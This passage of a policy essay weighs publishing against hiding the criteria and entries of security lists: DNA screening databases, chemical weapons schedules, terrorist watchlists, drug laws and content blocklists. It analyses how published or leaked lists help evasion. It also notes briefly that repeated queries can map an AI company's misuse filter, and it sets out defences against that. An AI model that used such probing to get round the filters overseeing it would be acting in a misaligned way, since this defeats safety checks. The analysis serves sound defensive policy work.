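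Managed access has drawbacks. Participants at an earlier workshop saw a conflict between inviting many people to contribute and limiting what those people learned (Beal, Carter and colleagues, 2022, *Workshop Report: Testing Sequence Screening*). If only a few organisations can see the entries, fewer people can notice mistakes. Small or little-known laboratories may also struggle to get approval, as they may with AI companies' exemptions. Excluding them would hurt screening too, because the consortium wants more expertise on diseases that occur in only a few regions.

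*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a statement by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, also proposes secrecy about the companies. It calls for "strategic ambiguity", meaning that public information should not make it easy to compare how strictly different companies screen. But HHS's list of approved suppliers has to be public, because a laboratory can't follow the new policy without knowing where it may buy. Managed access to the database would not resolve this conflict, because the rules that customers must obey have to be public even where the database entries are not.

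### What chemical weapons inspectors publish

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, takes a more open approach and has three public lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as sarin, that states have used or developed as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more ordinary uses, including some that industry makes in large quantities. Some entries name one chemical, while others describe a family of chemicals by their common structure, so one entry covers many related substances.

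The treaty prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the schedules, and allows toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes in suitable amounts. The schedules set out what governments and companies must declare and what inspectors may come to examine, so inspectors have fewer routine ways to look for unlisted chemicals.

States amend the schedules through a public procedure. Any member state can submit a proposed change to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. The OPCW's director-general evaluates the proposal, and its Executive Council of 41 member states recommends whether to accept it. The change is adopted unless a state objects within 90 days, in which case the full conference of member states decides.

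No state used this procedure to add a chemical for more than two decades, even though the schedules were known to be incomplete. Soviet scientists had developed a group of nerve agents, now called Novichoks, late in the Cold War, and a chemist from the programme revealed its existence in 1992. The negotiators finished the treaty that year without listing the agents. Governments that knew more about them kept the details secret, partly because a public entry would have shown every reader which chemicals were worth investigating.

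In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a woman died after coming into contact with the poison months later. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1. Russia, which denied responsibility for the attack, made its own proposal. In November 2019, the member states adopted both sets of amendments by consensus, and they took effect in June 2020. These were the first additions to the schedules.

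The attack weakened the case for secrecy, because scientists and journalists were already discussing the agents openly. It also strengthened the case for listing them, which would oblige states to declare any stocks and production and would bring the agents under the many national laws that refer to the schedules. The member states accepted the remaining risk of spreading knowledge. Their decision does not show that listing the agents in 1992, when far fewer people knew about them, would have been wise.

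The comparison gives some support for publishing broad categories. The chemical schedules have been public since the 1990s, and governments and companies could not easily have applied a secret version. But the schedules are short, and governments can describe many chemicals by family. A DNA database may contain hundreds of thousands of sequences, and the most useful entries are often the most specific. Amending the schedules is also slow. The Novichok amendments took effect about 20 months after the first proposal, whereas SecureDNA's curators can add a temporary entry for a new virus within a day.

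An omission matters more in a DNA screening database than in the chemical weapons schedules. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans weapons according to their purpose, so Novichok weapons were illegal even during the 22 years that governments left the agents off its schedules. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans weapons by purpose, and it has no schedules. Its ban applies to the person who places a DNA order, but screening software can't detect a purpose. If a synthesis company's database lacks a dangerous sequence, the company has to rely on its staff to notice something wrong with the order or the customer.

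## Whether published criteria help people evade a monitor

Publishing a target list can do harm even when the entries contain no dangerous knowledge. A group that could look up its members' names on the terrorist watchlist could send someone who isn't listed, even though the names wouldn't help anyone build a bomb. Some other lists have entries that might help a weapon maker directly, such as a description of a Novichok agent or a catalogue of harmful genes.

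The Threat Screening Center has said in its public answers to common questions that if it revealed who was on the watchlist, terrorists could work out in advance which of their members officers were likely to question or detain. HSToday's *GAO*, a guide to finding out one's own status, attributes the policy of neither confirming nor denying a listing to "security concerns". The Center's reason applies to the entries on a list, but governments and companies often extend it to the criteria for listing, where it is much weaker.

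### What has to be true for secrecy to help

The argument for secrecy has four premises:

- The adversary does not already know what the monitor flags.
- The adversary can change their behaviour cheaply.
- The change gets them past the monitor and still lets them do the harm.
- Honest people would gain little from publication.

An evader benefits from publication only by learning something new, acting on it and still succeeding, so the chances multiply. Suppose a secret monitor would flag A attackers. Let k be the share who do not already know the rule, c the share of those who could change their behaviour cheaply, and s the share of those for whom the change would work. Publication then lets through

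A × k × c × s

more attackers. With 40 attackers and each share at one half, that is five. If officials rewrite the rule so that only one attacker in 20 can adapt to it cheaply, the figure falls to one half. The numbers are invented, but they show that a government can reduce the cost of publication by writing better rules. It can then weigh what remains against the benefit to everyone else.

A man who has trained with an armed group can guess that the US government would want him on the watchlist, even if he has never read its reasonable suspicion standard. The test for the No Fly List has been public for years, and there is no public record of an attacker using it to get past screeners. Such a man would probably learn more from the unpublished guidance on sources and corroboration, but he couldn't easily use it because he doesn't control who informs on him.

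Publishing a list's entries is different from publishing its criteria, because a group's leaders know what their members have done but not which of them the government has identified. If the watchlist had been public in December 2009, the people who sent Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab to bomb a flight to Detroit could have confirmed that he was not on it and would face no special check. If he had been on it, they could have replaced him.

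How easily someone can evade a published criterion depends on whether it describes the harmful conduct or only a clue to it. A person who wants to avoid matching a rule about preparing for terrorism has to stop preparing for terrorism. A clue, such as an unusual way of buying a ticket, is much easier to avoid.

Banking offers a well-documented example of a published rule based on a clue to wrongdoing. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and the threshold is public. Some customers split their deposits to avoid a report, which Congress made a crime in 1986. Banks must also report suspicious transactions below the threshold, and may not tell the customer. The government thus kept a clear public rule and added monitoring that is harder to predict.

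The difficulty of adapting to a published entry often depends on how hard it is to find a substitute for what is listed. A listed person can't easily become someone else, especially when the record includes fingerprints, but an organisation can send another member, and an uploader can edit a video.

Evading a published criterion sometimes makes the conduct less harmful. GIFCT's behavioural tests for its hash-sharing database require a call for violence. A propagandist who cuts that call from a video may keep it out of the database, but the video is then less harmful, so GIFCT should welcome this kind of evasion. When a terrorist group replaces a listed attacker with an unlisted one, however, the planned attack is unchanged.

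Whether publishing a list helps targets evade the monitor also depends on what the monitor does after a match. The US Treasury publishes the names, aliases and birth dates of people under terrorism sanctions, because banks and businesses have to know whose assets to freeze. Some targets hide behind front companies, but a target who reads his own entry still can't withdraw the money in a frozen account. If officers want to follow a suspect secretly and learn whom he meets, the operation may fail as soon as he learns he is on the list. An agency that uses one list for both purposes has to keep all of it secret enough for covert surveillance.

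Publishing criteria helps honest people. A scientist who knows which sequences cause a DNA company to ask questions can send her permits with the order. A charity that knows which groups a government has designated can avoid paying them. Readers can also object that a published criterion is too broad. Publishing entries helps people who are wrongly listed, though many would prefer a private notice to seeing their names in public, and separate notification rules could provide much of the same benefit.

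### Kerckhoffs's principle and Swire's model

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed six principles for military ciphers. The best known is that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Soldiers still keep the key (the setting that scrambles their messages) secret. They can change it in minutes, whereas redesigning the machine could take years.

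The criteria of a target list correspond roughly to a cipher machine, and the entries to its key. Many people learn the criteria, including nominators, reviewers, lawyers and former staff, so a monitor that fails once outsiders read them was already fragile. The comparison is less helpful for entries, because an army can replace a lost key with another random one, while an agency can't swap a real suspect's name for a random name and still monitor the suspect. A leaked entry therefore does more lasting damage than a leaked key, even though agencies share the terrorist watchlist far more widely than any army would share a key.

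Peter Swire, an American law professor, asked in 2004 how far Kerckhoffs's principle applies outside cryptography. According to the summary of his paper in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he began with two slogans that can't both be right everywhere, the computer scientists' "there is no security through obscurity" and the soldiers' "loose lips sink ships". He asked separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Combining the two answers gives four cases, which apply to different parts of the lists described so far.

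| Swire's case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example from a target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | A ruling that ribosomal RNA is harmless |
| Military | High | Low | The name of a suspect under quiet surveillance |
| Information sharing | High | High | A newly designed harmful protein that screening tools miss |
| Public domain | Low | Low | The name of a microbe that governments already list |

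Classifying these examples is a matter of judgement, and some would be classified differently if circumstances changed. The military case assumes that the defenders can identify one another and take orders. Disclosure does more good when there are many defenders with no private channel and no chain of command. Synthesis companies fall in between. They are few enough for a government to vet, but they work in many countries and no single authority can instruct them all.

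Swire also explained why secrecy becomes less effective over time. A hidden trap works best against the first attack, and attackers who can easily try again learn something from each attempt. Firewalls and mass-market software face such repeated attempts all the time. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy centre, restates the condition: secrecy makes more sense when probing a system is impossible, expensive or pointless. By that standard, secrecy protects an upload filter poorly, because a user loses almost nothing when an upload fails. It protects the No Fly List better, because testing the list requires a person, a ticket and some risk of arrest.

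### Lazear's road

Economists have studied a related question about police patrols. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) used speeding drivers as a metaphor to study whether schools should tell pupils exactly what an exam will cover.

Suppose the police can patrol 10 miles of a 100-mile road. A driver gains 5 from speeding on any one mile, in the same units as the fine. If the police choose the 10 miles at random and keep them secret, the driver faces a 10 per cent chance of a patrol on each mile.

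With a fine of 100, the expected fine for speeding on a mile is 10. That is more than the gain of 5, so secrecy deters speeding on the whole road. Announcing the locations would deter it on only the 10 patrolled miles.

If the police keep their locations secret, a fine of 40 gives an expected fine of only 4, and the driver speeds everywhere. If they announce the locations, the driver slows down for those 10 miles because speeding there will certainly cost 40, so announcing is now the better policy.

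In general, secrecy deters everywhere when

fine × (miles patrolled ÷ total miles) > gain from speeding

which here means a fine above 50. Below that level, random patrols are too thin a threat and the police do better to concentrate it. Lazear drew the same conclusion for schools. For pupils who find learning costly, the best policy is to announce exactly what the test requires.

This is an argument for keeping the entries on a target list secret when the list is fairly complete. Suppose a DNA database covers 90 per cent of the sequences that would serve an attacker's purpose. If the attacker can't tell which, and the gain and penalty are still 5 and 40, the expected penalty is 36. If the list were published, the attacker could choose from the remaining 10 per cent and expect no penalty.

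Lazear's model does not support keeping the criteria secret. In it, drivers know the speed limit and are unsure only where the police are. If the limit were also secret, careful drivers would not know how to obey it.

A list also differs from the road in several ways. A driver who slows down for 10 announced miles speeds less overall. An attacker needs only one way through, so announcing a tenth of what a monitor flags may send the attacker to the other nine-tenths. Patrols can move every day, whereas list entries usually stay in place for years, which gives people time to discover them. Lazear's drivers care about fines, but someone who expects to die in an attack may not, in which case a monitor has to find the attacker rather than deter them. The example also leaves out harm to innocent drivers, while every real list flags some people by mistake.

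### Publishing the odds but not the draw

Police can also announce how likely a check is and keep each day's patrol locations secret. On Lazear's road with a fine of 40, they could declare a zone of 79 miles and send the 10 patrols to random places inside it. Each mile in the zone would then have a 12.7 per cent chance of a patrol, so the expected fine would be about 5.06, just above the gain from speeding.

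| Policy | Miles without speeding, fine of 100 | Miles without speeding, fine of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret patrols across the whole road | 100 | 0 |
| Exact locations announced | 10 | 10 |
| 79-mile zone announced, patrols secret within it | 79 | 79 |

With the lower fine, partial disclosure does far better than either full secrecy or full disclosure. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) developed a similar idea into a theory of policing in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*. Police sometimes watch one place or period much more intensively than others for no obvious reason. In their theory, such crackdowns can be part of the best strategy even for police who only want to minimise crime, because spreading officers evenly may deter nobody. Eeckhout and his co-authors considered speeding, drug interdiction and screening for terrorists, and found support for several of the theory's predictions.

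A DNA company could announce that its biologists examine a random 2 per cent of the orders that its software has cleared. Someone who placed 50 such orders would have about a 64 per cent chance of having at least one examined, and knowing the rate would not help them predict which orders the biologists would pick. The company would also learn how often its software misses something, which it can't discover by looking only at flagged orders.

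Random checks take up a lot of innocent people's time. In the earlier example, 10 million travellers a day produced 24 false flags. Randomly searching 2 per cent of them would affect 200,000 people a day, nearly all of them harmless. These searches do not single anyone out, though, and a traveller picked at random does not get a record as a suspect. Random checks suit places where a check is quick and the potential harm is serious.

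People must also believe the announced rate for it to deter attackers. A company that promised to check 2 per cent but checked nobody would save money and deter just as many attackers until they found out. An outside auditor would need the records of past draws to confirm that they took place and were random.

### When honest people have to guess the rule

Secrecy can also make a monitor less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that decides which loan applicants to approve. Applicants can change some of their details to look better, for instance by taking out another credit card. Researchers had already designed rules that account for this, but assumed that applicants know the rule. The paper examines what happens when the bank keeps such a rule secret, so that applicants must guess it from other people's results.

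Suppose that people with a credit score of 600 or above would repay a loan and people below 600 would not, and that any applicant can raise their score by up to 50 points without becoming more likely to repay. A bank that expects this sets its cut-off at 650. If it publishes the cut-off, an applicant at 600 raises her score to 650 and gets the loan, but an applicant at 599 can't reach 650, so the bank lends to everyone who would repay and no one else.

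Suppose the bank now hides its cut-off of 650, and applicants guess that it is 630. Someone at 610 raises his score to 630 and stops there, so the bank refuses him. Someone at 640 thinks she already qualifies, does nothing and is also refused. The bank wrongly turns away everyone from 600 to 649, all of them good customers. If applicants instead guess 670, which is wrong by the same 20 points, the bank loses only those from 600 to 619, who think the cut-off is out of reach and give up.

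Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

error rate with applicants guessing − error rate with the rule published

A bank that keeps its rule secret can make many more mistakes than it would if it published the rule. This can happen even when applicants guess the rule almost correctly, because those who change their details tend to end up right at the cutoff they think the bank uses.

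They also prove that secrecy increases the error rate whenever it changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice the published rule's error rate. Suppose the published rule misjudges 5 per cent of applicants and secrecy changes the outcome for 12 per cent. Corrected mistakes can account for at most 5 of those 12 percentage points, so at least 7 must be new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

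Secrecy can also help the bank. In one simulation, with applicants drawn from two overlapping bell curves, it continued to help however much the applicants learned. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with first showing that a learner in this setting can reduce its error by releasing its full rule.

One study tested the effect of keeping a decision rule secret, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending website. It simulated how applicants would adjust six details, such as their available credit. When the simulated applicants had seen only a few past decisions, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the good applicants whom a published rule would have approved were refused. Even after each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, secrecy still raised the error rate by about 4 points.

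These figures come from simulated behaviour, and the correct answer in each case was defined as Prosper's own risk grade, not whether the borrower repaid. They show that the price can be large with realistic data, but they don't measure what any real lender loses.

The researchers also used Prosper's old social network to see who is hurt most by a hidden rule. One user would have qualified with her true details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused loans. She inferred the wrong rule from their results, changed her application and was refused. People with many connections guessed the rule more accurately. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* describes related work by Bechavod and colleagues, who studied how a hidden rule becomes unfair when people see results only from others like themselves.

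These results matter most for honest people who have to adapt to a monitor, such as researchers who want an exemption from an AI company's filters, laboratories ordering DNA, and journalists deciding how to write about a banned group. If they must guess what reviewers want, some will be refused for no good reason and others will not apply. The results have little bearing on ordinary air passengers, because a passenger who shares a suspect's name can't adjust anything to avoid a false match, however clearly the government explains its rules.

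In the model, secrecy changes results only by turning approvals into refusals. It blocks some cheats but also some honest people, and the price of opacity is positive because the bank counts a wrongful approval and a wrongful refusal as equally bad. In the example with 12 per cent, secrecy might block 5 bad applicants for every 7 good ones. The bank would lose by that, but an agency that considered one missed attacker 100 times worse than one wrongful refusal would gain.

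The model shows that secrecy can reduce accuracy, which officials overlook when they treat it as the safe choice. This alone does not establish that a security agency should publish its rules. The agency has to estimate how many honest people its secrecy harms and decide whether the extra protection justifies that harm.

### Drug laws and the substances they name

Drug laws provide the longest record of what happens after a government publishes a list of exact targets. The United Nations drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 name the substances they control, and most national laws began by doing the same. Chemists can make many unlisted compounds with similar effects. Around 2008, European shops and websites began selling many of these as "legal highs".

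The European Union's early warning system, through which governments report drugs new to the market, recorded 101 of them in 2014, the highest number for any year, and 47 in 2024. By the end of 2024, the European Union Drugs Agency was monitoring more than 1,000 new psychoactive substances.

The argument that published criteria help people evade them is close to correct for a list of named drugs. Sellers read the law, found a reasonably priced substitute and sold customers much the same experience. The substitutes were often still harmful, and sometimes more harmful, because nobody had tested them on people.

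Governments responded by defining families of chemicals instead of naming single ones, but a published family can also be too narrow. In December 2009 the United Kingdom adopted a generic definition for many synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the active ingredient in cannabis. Manufacturers moved to compounds outside the definition, and the government widened it in 2013 and again in 2016.

China's controls had a wider effect because its factories supplied much of the world market. In May 2019, China banned fentanyl-related substances as a class. New fentanyl variants then became rare in Europe, but nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids, took their place. Some nitazenes are stronger than fentanyl. All seven new opioids that European countries reported in 2024 were nitazenes, and China banned them as a class in July 2025.

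The United Kingdom also tried defining drugs by their effect. Its Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 prohibits supplying almost anything that people take to alter their mental state, with exemptions for alcohol, tobacco, caffeine and others. A Home Office review in 2018 found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs. Open sales largely ended, although some of the trade moved to street dealers. A seller can't escape this criterion with a small chemical change, because a drug that no longer affects the mind has no buyers. But the criterion is broad, so courts and officials had to decide how the Act applied to products such as nitrous oxide, which also has ordinary uses in medicine and catering.

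This record does not show the effect of publication alone, because new drugs also appear when they are cheap to make, easy to post or in fashion. The fall from 101 new substances to 47 came after both broader laws in Europe and controls in China, and the number of new substances is a poor measure of how many people take them. There is also no secret drug law to compare with, since people can't obey a criminal law they are not allowed to read.

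Even so, the timing of the substitutions is good evidence that sellers adapt to the exact entries on a public list. It is also evidence that better criteria can restore some of the effectiveness lost through publication. Some biologists similarly want DNA companies to list harmful functions instead of organisms, though a harmful function is harder to establish from a sequence than a drug's effect is from its users.

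### Meta's list of dangerous organisations

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans certain groups and people from its platforms and removes posts that praise or support them. Its rules describe the kinds of organisation it bans, such as terrorist groups, hate groups and criminal gangs, but it has refused to publish the full list of names. As with the No Fly List, the criteria are largely public and the entries are secret, but here users need to know which organisations are banned to follow the rule against praising them.

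In January 2021, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked the company to publish its list of dangerous organisations and individuals, or at least some examples. The Board was reviewing Facebook's removal of a post containing a quotation that its user attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. The user meant the comparison as a criticism of Donald Trump, and the Board restored the post.

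A case that July showed that secrecy can also keep a company from noticing its own errors. Instagram had removed a post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, whom Meta had listed. Internal guidance from 2017 allowed users to discuss the conditions of his imprisonment, but Meta had lost track of that guidance for three years. Moderators did not know about the exception, and users could not point it out because Meta had never made it public.

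In October 2021 The Intercept published a leaked version of Facebook's list, with more than 4,000 entries. Facebook defended the secrecy by saying that it works against adversaries, and that secrecy limits legal and security risks and gives groups fewer ways around the rules. But Facebook had already told moderators about the list and enforced it on billions of users, so a banned group could often tell from its own removed pages that it was listed. Nearly 1,000 entries cited the US government's public list of terrorism sanctions. For those, publication could reveal only that Facebook applied the US list, which a careful reader might have assumed.

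Meta's argument is more plausible for a small group that the company has identified but not yet removed, because members might change the group's name or move their followers elsewhere before moderators act. Meta could address this by publishing an entry only after acting on it, as the US Treasury does when it announces sanctions and freezes assets at the same time. Publication also raises fears for staff who investigate violent groups, but the list need not name any investigators.

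There appears to be no published measurement of whether banned groups evaded Meta's moderators more often after the leak. The leak should have been a useful test, because it made a large secret list public on a known date. Meta's regular reports count the posts it removes, but that number could fall because groups hid better, posted less or left for another platform. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare newly exposed groups with groups that were already on public sanctions lists, using account data that Meta holds. Without such a study, the leak supports neither the company's prediction of harm nor the claim that publication was harmless.

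In March 2024 the Board made a more modest recommendation, that Meta explain how it designates organisations and publish the number in each tier of the list and how many it adds and removes each year. A banned group could not learn its own status from those totals, but the public could use them to see whether the list was growing.

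## How secret lists leak or are inferred

Secrecy gives no protection against someone who already has a copy of the target list, so its benefit depends on how long the list stays secret. A list can leak through the organisations that hold copies or through a person who decides to publish it, and people can infer its contents by testing the monitor and observing how it responds.

### Copies in many hands

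The US government shares its terrorist watchlist widely. In July 2010 it had arrangements to exchange data on suspects with 18 foreign partners, according to *Sharing With International Partners*, an official account. By 2024 it had more than 80. Within the United States, GAO counted 2,198 police forces and other non-federal law-enforcement bodies that had reported at least one confirmed encounter with a listed person in the six fiscal years to 2024. Timothy Groh, deputy director of the centre that runs the list, told a federal court that the government had also shared it with some 1,400 other institutions that have security staff. The government had previously denied sharing it with organisations such as universities and hospitals, according to JURIST's *Muslim advocacy group asks Congress to investigate terrorist watchlist* (2019).

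How much these users could reveal depends on how much of the list they receive. An organisation that receives a whole file of names can expose all of them at once. A police officer who looks up a driver learns only about that driver, so an indiscreet officer reveals one entry at a time. The alert tells officers not to inform the person, but GAO found that the FBI does not check whether states train officers to protect watchlist information.

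Suppose that n holders each have a copy, that each has the same chance p of leaking it in a given year, and that one holder's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely. The list stays secret only if every holder keeps it secret, so the chance of at least one leak that year is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 80 holders has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the list, the chance that all of them keep it secret is 0.99^80, or about 45 per cent. That leaves a 55 per cent chance of at least one leak.

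| Holders | Yearly chance for each | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1% | 17% | 84% |
| 80 | 1% | 55% | More than 99.9% |
| 80 | 0.1% | 8% | 55% |

The yearly chances are invented, since nobody has published a real rate. The formula also assumes that holders leak independently. If they all run the same faulty software, their leaks will tend to happen together, which makes a year with no leak more likely than the formula suggests and a bad year worse. But for the same average chance, a leak is more likely when a few holders are much more careless than the rest.

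The formula also covers unnoticed thefts. In *No-Fly List Exposed* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier infers that the No Fly List must have reached every major government that wanted it, because the US government used to give it to every airline. He offers no direct evidence, but a foreign intelligence service that had stolen the list would be unlikely to reveal the theft.

Copies of secret lists sometimes turn up online. In 2021 Volodymyr Diachenko, a security researcher, found what looked like a detailed copy of the terrorist watchlist, with 1.9 million entries, on an open server with a Bahraini IP address. He told the Department of Homeland Security the same day, but the server stayed online for about three more weeks. The government never confirmed to him that the list was genuine.

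An agency can reduce the number of copies of a secret list by doing the checks itself instead of handing out the list. The TSA had made this change for airline passengers by the end of 2010, and airlines now send it their passengers' details to check. But at least one airline still had a 2019 copy of the No Fly List, which a hacker found in January 2023.

### The No Fly List on an airline's server

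A Swiss hacker known as maia arson crimew was searching for exposed servers and found one that CommuteAir, a regional airline in Ohio, used for testing. The Daily Dot, which broke the story, reported that the server held a file called "NoFly.csv" that had more than 1.5 million entries, each with a name and date of birth. SC Magazine reported that a second file contained over 250,000 entries for people whom airports should search more thoroughly. The airline confirmed that the data were real.

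The number of people in the file supports the airline's account, although an expert who spoke to The Daily Dot suspected from its length that it was the whole terrorist watchlist. As on the full watchlist, entries far outnumbered people. Garofalo (2024), in *Singular Purpose*, estimated from the frequency of aliases that his copy covered 80,000 to 120,000 people. That copy had 1,048,575 entries, exactly as many as fit in an Excel worksheet below a header row, so his software probably cut off at least 450,000. Including those raises his estimate to about 115,000 to 170,000 people, still far below the million or so on the full watchlist.

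Garofalo sorted the names by origin and classed about 94 per cent as Islamic or Middle Eastern. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil-rights group, studied the leaked data itself and put the share of Muslim names at 98 per cent, according to the Bridge Initiative, a Georgetown University project on Islamophobia. Both figures depend on guessing religion or ancestry from a name, and a person with 70 aliases counts 70 times. Garofalo argues that the share is far too high, because Muslims and people of Middle Eastern heritage committed only 22 per cent of the terrorist attacks in the United States that he counted from 10 September 2001 onwards. But he also reports that only about 1,000 of the 81,000 people on the list in 2016 were US citizens, so attacks inside the United States are a poor basis for judging who is on it.

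Names and birth dates alone reveal few errors. The Daily Dot reported an entry whose birth year would make the person eight. The youngest person Garofalo found was born in January 2009, and he thought the entry might be an alias of an Islamic State member or refer to that member's child. The reasons for listing stay in TIDE, so outsiders can't tell whether such an entry is a mistake or deliberate.

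An older leak was more obviously embarrassing. In 2006 CBS News obtained a No Fly List of 44,000 names, which included the president of Bolivia and the head of Lebanon's parliament. The Intercept reports that the government, facing a public backlash, had cut the list to 4,000 names by late 2009. Other pressures may have contributed, but the episode suggests that exposure can lead officials to prune a list they had left alone.

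The 2023 leak does not appear to have led to any known attack or successful evasion. The hacker offered the file to journalists and researchers instead of publishing it, but an unknown person then posted it on a criminal forum, according to HotHardware's *Hacking Forum Exposes Entire US No Fly List Of Over 1.5M Names*. MuckRock's *CommuteAir no-fly-list leak (Transportation Security Administration)* is a public-records request to the TSA for any assessments of the damage, and none seems to be public. An agency might withhold evidence of harm, but it would also have a good reason to cite it when defending secrecy in court.

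Some suspects could have learned their status from the leak. Southern Poverty Law Center's *Rob Rundo, RAM Members Among Extremists on Leaked 'No-Fly' List* (2023) found that one member of the Rise Above Movement, a white supremacist group, was on the No Fly List and that seven others were on the list for extra searches. The leak also harmed innocent people on the list by publishing their names and birth dates as those of suspected terrorists.

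The age of the copy limits what an attacker could do with it. If names leave the No Fly List at about 1.7 per cent a year, the rate for the whole watchlist in 2022, then 93 per cent of the names in the file would still be on the list after four years. A man who found his own name could therefore be fairly sure he was still listed. A group looking for an unlisted member would learn much less, because officials could have added any of its members since 2019.

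### The watchlisting rulebook

In July 2014 The Intercept published the rules for the watchlist, a 166-page document from March 2013 called the Watchlisting Guidance. Attorney General Eric Holder had told a court that releasing it would give adversaries a road map for undermining the screening. According to the document, officials needed neither "concrete facts" nor "irrefutable evidence" to list someone. It also let one White House official temporarily move whole categories of people onto the No Fly List.

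A month later The Intercept published classified figures from August 2013. Of the 680,000 people then on the watchlist, the government recorded 280,000, or 41 per cent, as having no recognised affiliation with a terrorist group. This figure does not measure mistakes, since a person who plans an attack alone belongs on the list but has no group. The Intercept nevertheless presented it as evidence of a system out of control, and a former FBI agent it interviewed agreed. It is more worrying that officials had created more than 430,000 records of people in TIDE since 2010 and had deleted only 50,000 people whose link to terrorism they had disproved or who no longer met the criteria.

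In 2021 a judge sentenced Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for leaking documents to a reporter. Lawyers for people on the watchlist credit him with disclosing the rulebook. Prosecutors said that some of the documents he leaked had turned up in an online collection meant to help Islamic State fighters avoid detection. Most of his documents concerned drone warfare, though, and the prosecutors did not show that the watchlisting rules had helped anyone get past a check. Officials have since revised the guidance, most recently in 2023. GAO published the general standard for listing in 2025, so it seems very unlikely that Holder's warning applied to that part of the rulebook.

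### Australia's list of banned web pages

Outsiders can find errors more easily when they can examine the items on a list. Australia's communications regulator kept a secret list of web pages with prohibited content and supplied it to makers of filtering software. In March 2009, while the government was planning to make internet providers block such pages for everyone, WikiLeaks published what it said was the list.

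The leaked list had about 2,400 addresses. Australia's communications minister, Stephen Conroy, said the real list had contained 1,061 on the same date, but accepted that the two overlapped. WikiLeaks soon posted a newer, shorter version, which he conceded looked closer to the official one.

Many of the addresses were for images of child abuse, but journalists also found poker sites, legal pornography, and the websites of a boarding kennel and a Queensland dentist on the list. The dentist said intruders had once put pornographic material on his website and that he had fixed the problem by changing providers. The regulator may have been right to add the page, but nobody removed it when the reason for listing it no longer applied. While the list was secret, the dentist had no practical way to learn that his page was still on it.

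The case for secrecy was stronger here than for the watchlisting rules, because people who want child abuse images can use a list of working addresses to find them. Conroy called the publication grossly irresponsible. No study seems to have measured how many people used the list in that way, and researchers could not easily have done so without breaking the law. The government abandoned its plan for a mandatory filter covering this wider range of content in 2012, after years of criticism in which opponents often cited the dentist as an example.

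### Learning a list from the monitor's answers

Someone can learn what is on a secret list without seeing a copy. If a monitor blocks listed items, anyone who can submit many items and observe the results can work out which ones are listed. If the list contains exact entries, each result shows whether the submitted item is on it. If the matching rule is looser, as in an AI company's misuse filter, the results of many similar requests gradually show where the boundary lies.

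In *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System* (2005), Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, studied a filter that the British internet provider BT used to block sites with images of child abuse. He found that the filter's responses could help a user identify the sites on the secret list, including users who were looking for such images. That system is no longer in use, but the same general problem affects any monitor that responds to queries from strangers.

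Operators have three main defences, and each works best against a different kind of testing. The first is a limit on the number of queries per account. If each account gets 100 answers a day, testing 10,000 guesses takes 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts, so a limit does little unless the operator also knows who its users are.

The second defence is to identify users, which lets the operator connect accounts that belong to one person and investigate suspicious patterns. The third is to delay the answers. A one-week delay adds only a week to testing 10,000 guesses submitted together, but if each guess depends on the previous answer, 30 rounds take 30 weeks.

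All of these defences burden honest users. A laboratory that orders thousands of DNA fragments for an ordinary experiment may look much like someone testing a database, and a strict limit would delay its work. A week's delay matters far more to a team developing a diagnostic test during an outbreak than to a student. Requiring users to identify themselves may deter a journalist who needs to ask an AI model about weapons, and it creates a sensitive record of who asked what. The defences can also be flawed. Researchers found a weakness in SecureDNA's login procedure that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker get round its query limits.

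An operator can also protect a list by hiding matches from the people matched. When a police computer alerts only the officer, a driver on the watchlist may notice nothing unusual. This doesn't work for the No Fly List, because passengers notice when an airline refuses to let them board. Hiding matches also means that a person wrongly matched has no reason to complain, so the operator loses a chance to find the error.

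### Who learns the contents and who does not

Leaks and inference can leave the people a list is meant to stop better informed than the people it affects by mistake. A foreign intelligence service can steal a copy or receive one officially as a partner. A patient, well-funded group can pay for many tests. But an ordinary traveller has only one identity and no access to the database.

Even a public leak does little to correct this imbalance. In the 2023 file, the columns for citizenship, place of birth and passport number were empty, so a man with a common name might be unable to tell whether an entry referred to him. Readers also could not tell from the file who was still on the list, as the Southern Poverty Law Center noted of the Rise Above Movement. The leak gave adversaries useful clues without giving wrongly listed people an official decision to challenge.

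Officials can fairly reply that imperfect secrecy is still useful because it makes an attack harder or more likely to fail. Stealing or buying a list takes effort and can attract attention, and whoever obtains it has to decide whether the copy is genuine and recent enough to risk a group member's life on. A small group may never get a copy that an intelligence service obtained years earlier.

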